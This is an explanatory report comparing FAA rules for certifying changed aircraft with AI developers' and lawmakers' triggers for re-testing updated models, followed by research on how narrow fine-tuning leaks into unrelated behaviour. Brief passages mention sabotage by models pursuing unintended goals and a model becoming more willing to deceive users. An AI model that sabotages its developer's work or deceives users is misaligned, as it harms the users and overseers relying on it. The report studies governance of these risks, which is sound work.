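
The two improvements address what the accident crews experienced. A false reading should be less likely to set off warnings, and pilots will be able to silence any that occur. The MAX will still lack the full alerting system that the Act requires of later applicants.

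### The attempt to amend the Changed Product Rule

Section 117 of the 2020 Act required the FAA to re-examine how it approves changed aircraft and to make sure it assesses each one as an integrated whole. Congress also asked whether to set a time limit on amending a certificate, and whether a feature such as a new flight control system should rule out an amendment.

The FAA formed a working group with regulators from Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan. The group's report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), rejected a fixed time limit. MITRE had also advised against one after weighing costs and benefits in a study for the FAA. It suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and making those harder to negotiate away.

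The working group similarly proposed that whenever regulators adopt a new standard, they consider setting a date after which no manufacturer could revert to the old one. This would partly meet Britain's objection in 2000 that unaffected areas could keep outdated standards indefinitely. The group also wanted to create an advisory board to make classification decisions more consistent, and to abolish the allowance for secondary changes, which lets manufacturers keep older standards for alterations that another change makes necessary.

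In April 2024 the FAA asked an advisory committee of manufacturers and trade associations to develop the ideas further. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) contains the 14 recommendations the committee submitted that December. They cover when a change needs a new certificate, what makes a change significant, how to find affected areas and how to record the result. The FAA asked for more detail in July 2025. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated July 8, contains the committee's response, with revised definitions, worked examples and proposed wording.

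### A fixed point of comparison

The working group's most important idea was a reference type design, a fixed model against which the FAA would measure later changes when deciding whether an aircraft needs a new certificate. The reference would normally be the aircraft as first certified. A later model could serve as the reference only if the manufacturer showed that the whole aircraft met the standards in force when it applied, with no exceptions for older parts.

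Under a fixed reference, the MAX would have been compared with the original 737 of 1967, unless Boeing had brought a later model fully up to date. Boeing instead compared it with the 737-800, which already included three decades of changes. A fixed reference would prevent a manufacturer from making a long series of changes look small by comparing each model only with the one before it.

The industry committee did not generally favor the idea, but it suggested how it could work. A certificate could have several reference designs, each meeting a single version of the standards throughout the aircraft. Special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety would still be available, as they are for a new design. The version of the standards would depend on when the manufacturer first applied, so that a delayed project would not have to meet a higher standard.

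In one of the committee's examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to put a new engine on an existing airliner and expects approval by December 2027. A two-year delay moves the effective application date to February 2025. The changed parts must then meet standards up to Amendment 25-152, which updated the system safety rule, but the aircraft can still become a reference design under Amendment 25-148. The manufacturer also seeks an exception to keep existing systems with only local adaptations under the older system safety rule. The committee sees little safety benefit in updating these systems, and that may often be right. But MCAS extended an existing trim system, so the FAA would need to look closely at what each adaptation does.

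A fixed reference would reveal more of the accumulated change, but the committee would also raise the threshold for requiring a new certificate. Under current guidance, a change is substantial when most of the existing evidence no longer applies. The committee would count a change as substantial only if "none or only a minimal amount" of the old data could be reused. It also asked for relief for products already approved or in development. Together, these proposals could let a manufacturer keep amending an old certificate even after comparison with the fixed reference showed how much the design had changed.

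The committee still gives the same five kinds of example of a substantial change to an airliner, such as moving the wing or flying faster than sound. It now mentions system architecture and how people use the controls when explaining them, but none is mainly a change to software or to the crew's role, the kind of example the Joint Authorities Technical Review had found missing. The committee still classes a switch from mechanical controls to full fly-by-wire, in which computers interpret the pilot's inputs, as significant rather than substantial. Its answer to Congress is therefore that a new flight control system would not by itself rule out an amended certificate.

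### The dispute over significant changes

In August 2025 the working group said the committee's first draft would probably lead to fewer changes being classed as significant. The draft limited "product level" changes, the only ones that can be significant, to those that affected an aircraft's key design and operational characteristics and made it distinct from the earlier model. The working group called this complex and imprecise, and said it would probably add subjectivity. It also objected that the wording seemed to require a change to both design and operational characteristics, when a change to either should be enough.

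The committee conceded both points. Its addendum defines a product level change as one that affects any of an aircraft's key characteristics, and leaves the existing tests to determine whether such a change is significant.

The working group thought a new safety standard could help make a change significant, because it may show that the old certification assumptions are no longer sound. One of its examples was a redesigned cockpit on an aircraft certified before the current alerting standard. The committee disagreed. It argued that regulators would apply such a test inconsistently, and that manufacturers might abandon safety improvements if one new standard meant they had to meet all the others. It preferred to let the FAA require a later standard wherever the older one was inadequate. This would be a reasonable safeguard if the FAA used it readily, but the agency would again have to show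 that an old standard was inadequate, as it did before 2000.

The committee also rewrote the definition of the assumptions used for certification. The current definition lists pilot training among the things a change might invalidate. The new one covers crew requirements and how pilots interact with the aircraft but does not explicitly mention training, which is odd after the MAX.

### How to find what a change affects

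The committee's method for finding affected areas is its most promising proposal. The manufacturer would sort every component, function and characteristic of the aircraft into four categories. The committee illustrates them with a new wing:

| Category | Example | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The new wing | Show compliance again |
| Indirectly affected | The part of the fuselage that carries the wing's loads | Show compliance again |
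| Undetermined | The fuselage further forward and aft | Investigate, or treat it as affected |
| Unaffected | Fuselage sections where the loads have not changed | Rely on the earlier approval |

To resolve the undetermined areas, engineers might fly the airplane with strain gauges along the fuselage and compare the readings with those from the old model. If the loads differ at the last gauge, they have not found the edge of the affected area and must look further along. The final certification plan cannot leave any area undetermined. Under current guidance, engineers can overlook a connection because nobody asks about it. This approach would require them to show that an uncertain area is unaffected.

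A manufacturer can still use old test data to help show compliance, but having the data does not make an area unaffected by the design change. The manufacturer must also decide which areas are affected before it argues about cost. The committee initially let practicality influence that decision, but dropped that approach after the working group objected.

The first sorting might still have missed the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors, because only the consequences of a false reading had changed. The committee addresses this in a second step, for standards that apply across the whole aircraft. Under the system safety standard, the manufacturer must also include everything that contributes to a possible failure. That would include the sensors, because a single sensor could activate MCAS. For human factors, the manufacturer must consider how a new alert fits into the entire cockpit.

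Engineers would still have to trace the chain of failure correctly, and their starting assumptions could easily be wrong. One of the committee's new examples for helicopters classifies flight-deck software updates as not significant, provided they do not affect how the crew uses the aircraft, because they "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards", but the MCAS software did introduce such a hazard.

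### Public comment on exceptions

When the FAA excused the MAX from parts of the alerting standard, nobody outside the process could challenge Boeing's cost estimate. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress told the agency to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it grants an exception on the ground that compliance is impractical.

Most regulators in the working group had wanted to abolish that exception, but the committee would keep it. Under its plan, the manufacturer and the FAA would first agree on a proposed exception, remove confidential information and post the rest on an FAA website for comment. The FAA could skip this step if it thought the design was safe enough that comments would be unlikely to add anything, or if it had already consulted the public on a similar case.

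The committee would also put the commitment in the explanation accompanying the rule, not in the rule itself, which would make the commitment harder to enforce. Exceptions granted because a new standard would add little to safety would still be exempt from public comment, so a manufacturer might prefer to argue that a standard has little benefit rather than that it costs too much.

The committee proposed requiring the FAA to list "additional design requirements and conditions" on the certificate. These are safety features that a manufacturer offers in exchange for an exception. The FAA had applied them to the MAX without defining the term. Under the proposal, the exception would lapse if a later change made the features less effective.

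### What the FAA still has to decide

These proposals do not bind the FAA, because the committee's FAA charter, which ran until July 15, 2026, gave it a purely advisory role. All 23 voting members came from industry. Sixteen approved the addendum as written; six, including Boeing's representative, approved it with comments or exceptions; and one did not vote. An FAA official co-chaired the committee and foreign regulators sent observers, but none of them voted, so the result does not show that regulators agree.

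In June 2026 the FAA proposed simplifying its certification standards. The committee's addendum the following month still left the reference design and the new procedure for exceptions for the FAA to decide. The agency could adopt the method for finding affected areas by revising its guidance, but it would have to amend the regulations to introduce a reference design. That means publishing a proposal, considering comments and issuing a final rule, which took more than three years for the present rule.

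## When do AI developers and laws require a new version of a model to be tested afresh?

Most current rules call for a new assessment when a version is materially more capable than an earlier one, or when a change undermines the earlier argument that the model is safe. They rarely set a numerical threshold for either, and the developer usually decides whether its own release qualifies. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules. It relaxes several duties for a model that is no riskier than a suitable earlier one, but it does not exempt a version from testing merely because it is an update.

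Developers set out their own rules in safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will look for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable, or "frontier", models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks when writing laws.

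### Anthropic's numerical triggers

Until February 2026, Anthropic used two numbers to decide when a model needed a full assessment, which it called a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the rule as it had stood since October 2024. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

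- The model performed notably better on automated tests in risky areas, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
- Six months of post-training and similar improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer doubles both, effective compute rises fourfold.

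In a full assessment, Anthropic examined whether the model was likely to reach a capability level that called for stronger safeguards. One such level was the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary," although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

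The best feature of this rule was that it compared each new model with the last one fully assessed. Suppose Anthropic fully assessed a model and then released two more, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before. Neither step reaches four times, but the second release has 6.25 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it would have triggered a new assessment. The FAA uses the same principle when it adds up an airliner's weight increases since the manufacturer last updated the relevant standards.

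The six-month limit was cruder because Anthropic used calendar time, having no way to measure how much post-training had improved a model. The limit was originally three months, and Anthropic (2026) recorded in its history of the policy that it once finished its evaluations three days late. It doubled the interval because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That is a fair reason, but the change also allowed twice as much post-training to accumulate before anyone had to repeat the full assessment.

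### What Anthropic requires now

Anthropic dropped both numbers when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with every release. If it publicly releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest one, it has promised to publish a discussion of that model.

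Anthropic refined this rule in May. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 requires the company to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. A model that Anthropic uses only internally can also require an analysis, within 30 days, if it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models already analyzed.

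Under version 3.0, the reference point changed only when Anthropic published a new Risk Report. Now an analysis in a system card can change it too, so it can move more often. This is still better than comparing each version with the one before, because a model released without any public analysis does not become the new reference. But the analysis in a system card may be less thorough than one in a Risk Report, which Anthropic aims to hold to a higher standard.

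A more serious weakness is that the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has applied the trigger correctly. The old rule required a full assessment of a notably more capable model, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to publish an analysis, and the policy does not specify which tests should support it.

As a backstop, Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must include test results for every publicly deployed model, though Anthropic may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A version released just after that date might therefore not be covered for about seven months, when the next report is published, and it would not have to appear there if Anthropic had already withdrawn it.

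Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework," but they came to view the new policy more favorably, partly because Risk Reports cover some internal models and include the company's reasons for proceeding.

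### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, also started with a numerical threshold. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version covers every new frontier model, but it covers an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. It also covers an existing model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for example by letting customers train it further, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

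The rule for incremental updates is somewhat circular, because OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase only by testing the update. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, partly addresses this. Before deployment, the models it covers undergo evaluations that can be run at scale and indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave and more expensive tests by outsiders.

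OpenAI records the results in a Model Report. For models subject to EU law, it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined." Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or connections to OpenAI's other systems, and a serious incident. Every six months, it will also consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

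For smaller changes, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. This wording allows OpenAI to test each update but does not commit it to doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and before release.

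Google DeepMind made a similar change. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, a form of further training. Under the September 2025 framework, it assesses the risks of a new frontier model before the first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for later versions of the model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

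All three companies replaced numerical thresholds with judgment. The thresholds were probably somewhat arbitrary, since twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases cannot all be the point at which old test results stop being valid. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large a safety buffer it needed. Still, even a crude threshold can stop a company from persuading itself that each new release is too small a change to matter.

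### What developers published with new versions

Releases with similar-looking version numbers have come with very different safety documents:

| Model version | Released | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Addendum to the Claude 4 system card |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Its own system card and a separate report on sabotage risk |
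| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Its own system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Its own system card |

OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at coding and following instructions, but told reporters that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI already had stronger models, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to exceed them in dangerous capabilities. That is a weaker reason for omitting other safety results, because a company replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would want to know how the two differed, not how either compared with the strongest model available.

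Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4. The company concluded that the new version met neither of the numerical triggers in its policy, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic ran many of the tests anyway and published the results in an addendum, but a company can skip voluntary tests when it is in a hurry.

Claude Opus 4.6 received more scrutiny than its version number might suggest. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. The company was finding it harder to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and its judgments had become more subjective than it wanted. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but published the promised report in February 2026.

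OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex also had the version number of an incremental update, but it was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a level that calls for stronger safeguards.

Google has sometimes published its evidence late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental release, but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until April. People could already use the model by then, although "experimental" may have accurately described its maturity.

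More recent point releases have also undergone new assessments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of both OpenAI versions.

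The type of document a developer publishes only roughly indicates how thoroughly it tested a model. An addendum may report dozens of new tests, and a long system card may rely partly on old ones. But if the developer publishes no document, outsiders have nothing to examine.

### When EU law treats an update as the same model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for developers to comply. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to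 15 companies.

To apply these duties, the Commission must decide when an old model becomes a new one. Its approach changed between the draft and final versions of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the draft, a developer's own modifications could have created a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final version focuses on the large pre-training run, the initial stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. Anything the original developer does to the model after that run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Another law firm, Clifford Chance, interprets the guidelines the same way in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

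The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model differently from the model's original developer. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into the original training. The original developer could do the same amount of further training without creating a new model. This makes some sense, because the original developer already has duties for the model, while the other company would otherwise have none.

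The distinction can also affect deadlines. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If later training does not create a new model, a developer that keeps improving one of these older models could apparently claim the 2027 deadline for the improved version too. An outsider that substantially modified the same model could not. This closely resembles grandfathering, but the practical effect is probably small because the leading developers have released many newer models since August 2025.

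For a model that the Code already covers, belonging to the same lifecycle does not excuse an update from testing. A developer must carry out a full assessment before first releasing the model. It must do so again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The European Commission gives several examples of such grounds:

- Further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially changes what the model can do or tends to do.
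- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the original tests were materially inaccurate.

If the developer deliberately changes the model in such a way, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It may reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, much as Boeing could rely on earlier approvals for parts of the 737 that the MAX project did not affect. For the parts that need new tests, the Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases.

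The Code also requires a developer to describe in its Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. For its most capable models, the developer must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a new full assessment. It can skip this update if the model has not changed in its capabilities, its tendencies or what it can access and do, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

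OpenAI describes this duty more loosely than the Code does. It promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months, whereas the Code requires an update unless an exception applies. The Code's first exception applies only if the model has not changed in any of the listed respects. OpenAI's version applies if capabilities have not *materially* changed, and it leaves out the model's tendencies and access to tools. OpenAI might therefore not update its report after a change that made a model more willing to deceive users but no more capable. OpenAI's document is a public summary of its EU framework, so the company's internal rules may be closer to the Code.

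### The "similarly safe or safer" route

The Code relaxes some duties if a developer can show that a model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for the relaxed duties on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

The developer first needs a suitable reference model. Normally, this model has completed a full assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its report. A model released before the Commission published the Code in July 2025 can also serve, even if it never went through that process. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and behavior. Under the Code, a developer that built the model is presumed to know enough. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

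The new model must then meet three conditions:

- **Risk scenarios.** After identifying the model's risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- **Benchmark scores.** The model scores no higher than the reference model on all the relevant lightweight benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
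- **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, and must justify its use of the route in the Model Report.

The developer of a model that qualifies is exempt from some of the most burdensome outside scrutiny. It does not have to arrange independent evaluations before release or give outside researchers free access afterward to study the risk in question. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still identify the risks, run its own tests, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report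 to the AI Office.

The route is therefore narrower than aviation's amended type certificate. A derivative aircraft can rely on much of its predecessor's approval even if it performs better, but an AI model that is noticeably better than its predecessor will usually fail the benchmark condition. The route is most useful for smaller and cheaper models, or for updates that change a model's style without making it more capable.

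The Code's third condition partly makes up for the weakness of benchmarks by requiring the developer to consider differences that benchmarks can miss. MCAS would have looked harmless in a comparison of the MAX's range or speed with the NG's, and a model's new access to a tool might likewise leave its test scores unchanged. However, the condition covers only known differences and foreseeable increases in risk, so it can fail if the developer overlooks how a difference could increase risk, as in aviation.

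The treatment of older models is harder to defend. The drafting experts' statement listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models when the Code appeared. Any of them could apparently serve as a reference model without having completed the full assessment the Code now requires. By 2026 they had been in use for a year or more, which is useful evidence but not equivalent to an assessment.

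The Code does not clearly prevent a developer from comparing a second model with the first, then using the second as the reference for a third, and disregarding a minor increase each time. The Code describes models that use the route as having skipped parts of the full assessment, so the better reading is that they cannot become reference models. An explicit rule would be safer.

If a reference model loses its status, for instance because evidence emerges that it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to keep the newer model in use without the main reason for trusting it. The developer must still respond if it has grounds to think the newer model's own risks are unacceptable.

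The developer makes all these judgments first, but the AI Office can challenge them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. EU oversight is therefore closer to the FAA's than the companies' voluntary policies are, although the AI Office does not approve each model before release.

### State laws and federal access in the United States

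California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A system card can satisfy this requirement. The law mainly requires disclosure and does not prescribe which tests a developer must run.

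SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law does not define a substantial modification. The companies therefore both set the criteria and apply them. This flexibility is understandable, because a legislature would struggle to set a technical threshold that remained sensible for several years, but it works only if the companies commit to a usable test.

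OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53, but the document does not define a substantially modified model. It gives specific grounds for updating a Model Report only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. For other models, it says only that OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an update or believes the risks may have materially changed. This makes it hard to predict when an update would require a new transparency report under SB 53. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

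New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers revised the act to follow California's closely, including its duty to report on new and substantially modified models, so it leaves much the same room for judgment.

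The federal government has also begun to examine models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days in advance. The administration has refused to release information about the framework (The Information, November 2026), so the public does not know whether an update counts as a new model. OpenAI initially limited at least one point release, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

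The last column of the table shows what a developer can skip if an update does not meet the trigger or, under the EU's "similarly safe or safer" route, if the model qualifies.

| Regime | Trigger for reassessment or a new report | Comparison point | Who decides | What the developer can omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last fully assessed model | Anthropic | Further testing |
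| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose risks it has publicly analyzed | Anthropic | A separate analysis before the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | New frontier model, unexpected and significant rise in capability, or major change in deployment | Earlier model and its reports | OpenAI | The framework's evaluations |
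| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for models under EU law | Basis for accepting the risks is "materially undermined" | Existing Model Report | OpenAI | A report update |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Earlier version | Google DeepMind | A further risk assessment |
| EU Code, general rule | Justification for accepting the risks is "materially undermined"; every six months for the most capable models | Existing Model Report | Developer, with AI Office oversight | A new full assessment |
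| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" route | Model fails any of the conditions for the route | Safe reference model | Developer, with AI Office oversight | Independent evaluations, free access for researchers, six-monthly updates and a public summary |
| California, SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Existing frontier model | Developer, using its own published criteria | A new transparency report |
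| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Existing frontier model | Developer | A new transparency report |
| US pre-release access | Not public | Not public | Developer and federal government | Not public |

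## Do tests of an earlier model still describe an updated one?

Many test results from an earlier model still describe the updated one, but a developer cannot tell which ones from the update's purpose or version number. A narrow update can change answers on unrelated subjects while barely changing average accuracy. Testing the new version helps only if the tests cover the behavior that changed, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not. Outsiders usually cannot confirm that published results describe the model people are using.

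### How far a narrow update spreads

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how often an update changes a model's answers outside its intended subject. Their method begins before training. The developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the boundary later. After training, the old and new models answer the same questions. Leakage is the share of questions outside the declared scope on which their decisions differ:

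leakage = P(new decision ≠ old decision | question outside the declared scope)

Leakage includes any change outside an update's scope, even an improvement. A developer can measure it on ordinary user requests because the test does not require knowing the correct answers.

The main experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. A model's decision was the answer letter it gave the highest probability. Usama and Qadir worked mainly with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated some experiments on other models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They fine-tuned each main model separately for three tasks, with 2,000 examples each: answering medical questions, answering legal questions, and following an office rule to file science and technology news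 under business.

| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the scope | Decisions changed outside it (leakage) | Share of all changes that fell inside | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news filing | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
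| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news filing | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

(Anchoring, in the last column, is a training method that holds the new model close to the old one on other questions.)

In the models tested, only about 7 to 36 percent of the decisions that these narrow updates changed were inside the declared scope. That range depends partly on the mix of questions. Of every 1,000 questions put to Qwen, about 184 were medical, and the medical update changed its decision on 41 of those and about 81 of the other 816. A medical question was more than twice as likely to get a different answer, but non-medical questions accounted for two-thirds of the changes because there were so many more of them. The leakage rate, which is the share of out-of-scope decisions that changed, is therefore more informative. It was well above the background noise, since grouping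 the requests differently changed 0.7 percent of the original Qwen's decisions and just under 1 percent of Llama's.

A developer comparing only average accuracy would have missed most of this and concluded that the old results still held. The medical update raised Qwen's accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 percent of those decisions switched between right and wrong. About 4.4 percent became right and 3.3 percent became wrong, so the changes nearly canceled out. Another 2.2 percent moved from one wrong answer to another. For the medical and legal updates on both models, accuracy outside the update's scope never moved by more than 1.3 points, while 7 to 13 percent of decisions switched between right and wrong.

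The news-filing update did more obvious damage, cutting accuracy on other subjects by 7 to 11 points. In its training data, business was always option C, and science and technology was always option D. The models partly learned to prefer the letter C, and more than 80 percent of the decisions that leaked moved to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage fell to 7.9 percent on Qwen and 11.4 percent on Llama, still far above the noise.

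They also tried to predict which decisions would leak. Predictions based on a description of the update's purpose were little better than guesses. How close the original model had been to choosing a different answer was a better predictor, and a short trial run of the training usually gave the best forecast. But even with a forecast, a developer would have had to declare 19 to 40 percent of all questions in scope to keep leakage down to 5 percent. An engineer can at least follow the loads and the wiring to find which parts of an aircraft a change affects, whereas the subject of the training data was a poor guide to where the effects would appear in these models.

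### Updates that stayed contained

The usual precautions, such as training more gently or averaging the old and new models, either left too much leakage or sacrificed much of the intended change. Usama and Qadir found that leakage closely tracked how far the new model's answer probabilities had moved on questions outside the scope. The usual precautions do not limit this directly. Anchoring does. During training, the developer also gives the model questions in the format it will meet in use, and penalizes it for departing from the old model's probabilities:

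total loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence from the old model

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Anchoring cut leakage by two-thirds or more in all six cases in the table. Qwen still fully adopted the news-filing rule, but its small improvement in medicine fell from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

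Usama and Qadir could then certify that leakage was below 5 percent. They tested questions one at a time until they could rule out a higher rate, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving an update that leaked more. With a suitable penalty, all six updates passed after 200 to 1,750 questions, while none passed without anchoring. On a third model, Mistral-7B, however, the anchored updates usually failed.

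Leakage also accumulates over successive updates. After four ordinary updates, drift from the original model outside all four scopes had reached 19.0 percent on Qwen and 41.1 percent on Llama. With anchoring, it was 4.3 and 5.8 percent. If the final model differs from the original on a question that no update was meant to affect, at least one update must have changed that answer, so the total drift cannot exceed the sum of what each update leaked. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can therefore still calculate an upper limit on total drift. But that limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. At 5 percent leakage per update, it reaches 100 percent after 20 updates.

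Some updates needed no special treatment. Usama and Qadir trained the two main models on math problems with checkable solutions, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This changed only 0.8 to 2.0 percent of multiple-choice decisions outside math. But the models could already solve most of the problems, and their accuracy improved by at most 1.9 points, so there was little new behavior to spread. An update can also look contained in one test format but not in another. A weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8.1 points, and only 3.4 percent of its multiple-choice decisions outside math changed, but the update changed the substance of 36 percent of its short factual answers, compared with about 6 percent from noise.

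Refusals were more stable. On 720 unsafe requests, the medical updates changed whether the model refused in only 1.4 to 2.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 to 1.0 percent from noise. An old test of refusals would still have described the new model fairly well.

An average can still hide a serious failure in one area. In another experiment, an anchored update taught Qwen a set of altered facts. The update leaked only 5.3 percent overall, but it changed about 90 percent of Qwen's answers about closely related facts, which it was supposed to leave alone. A developer would have to certify such sensitive areas separately.

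The certificates cover multiple-choice decisions and, for the most part, written answers to the same questions, but not open-ended chat, which is how most people use these models. Regrouping the requests without updating the model changed the substance of 21 percent of Qwen's chat responses and 11 percent of Llama's. Ordinary updates changed 40 to 51 percent. Anchoring brought Qwen almost back to the noise level from regrouping alone, but that level was already far too high for even a 10 percent certificate.

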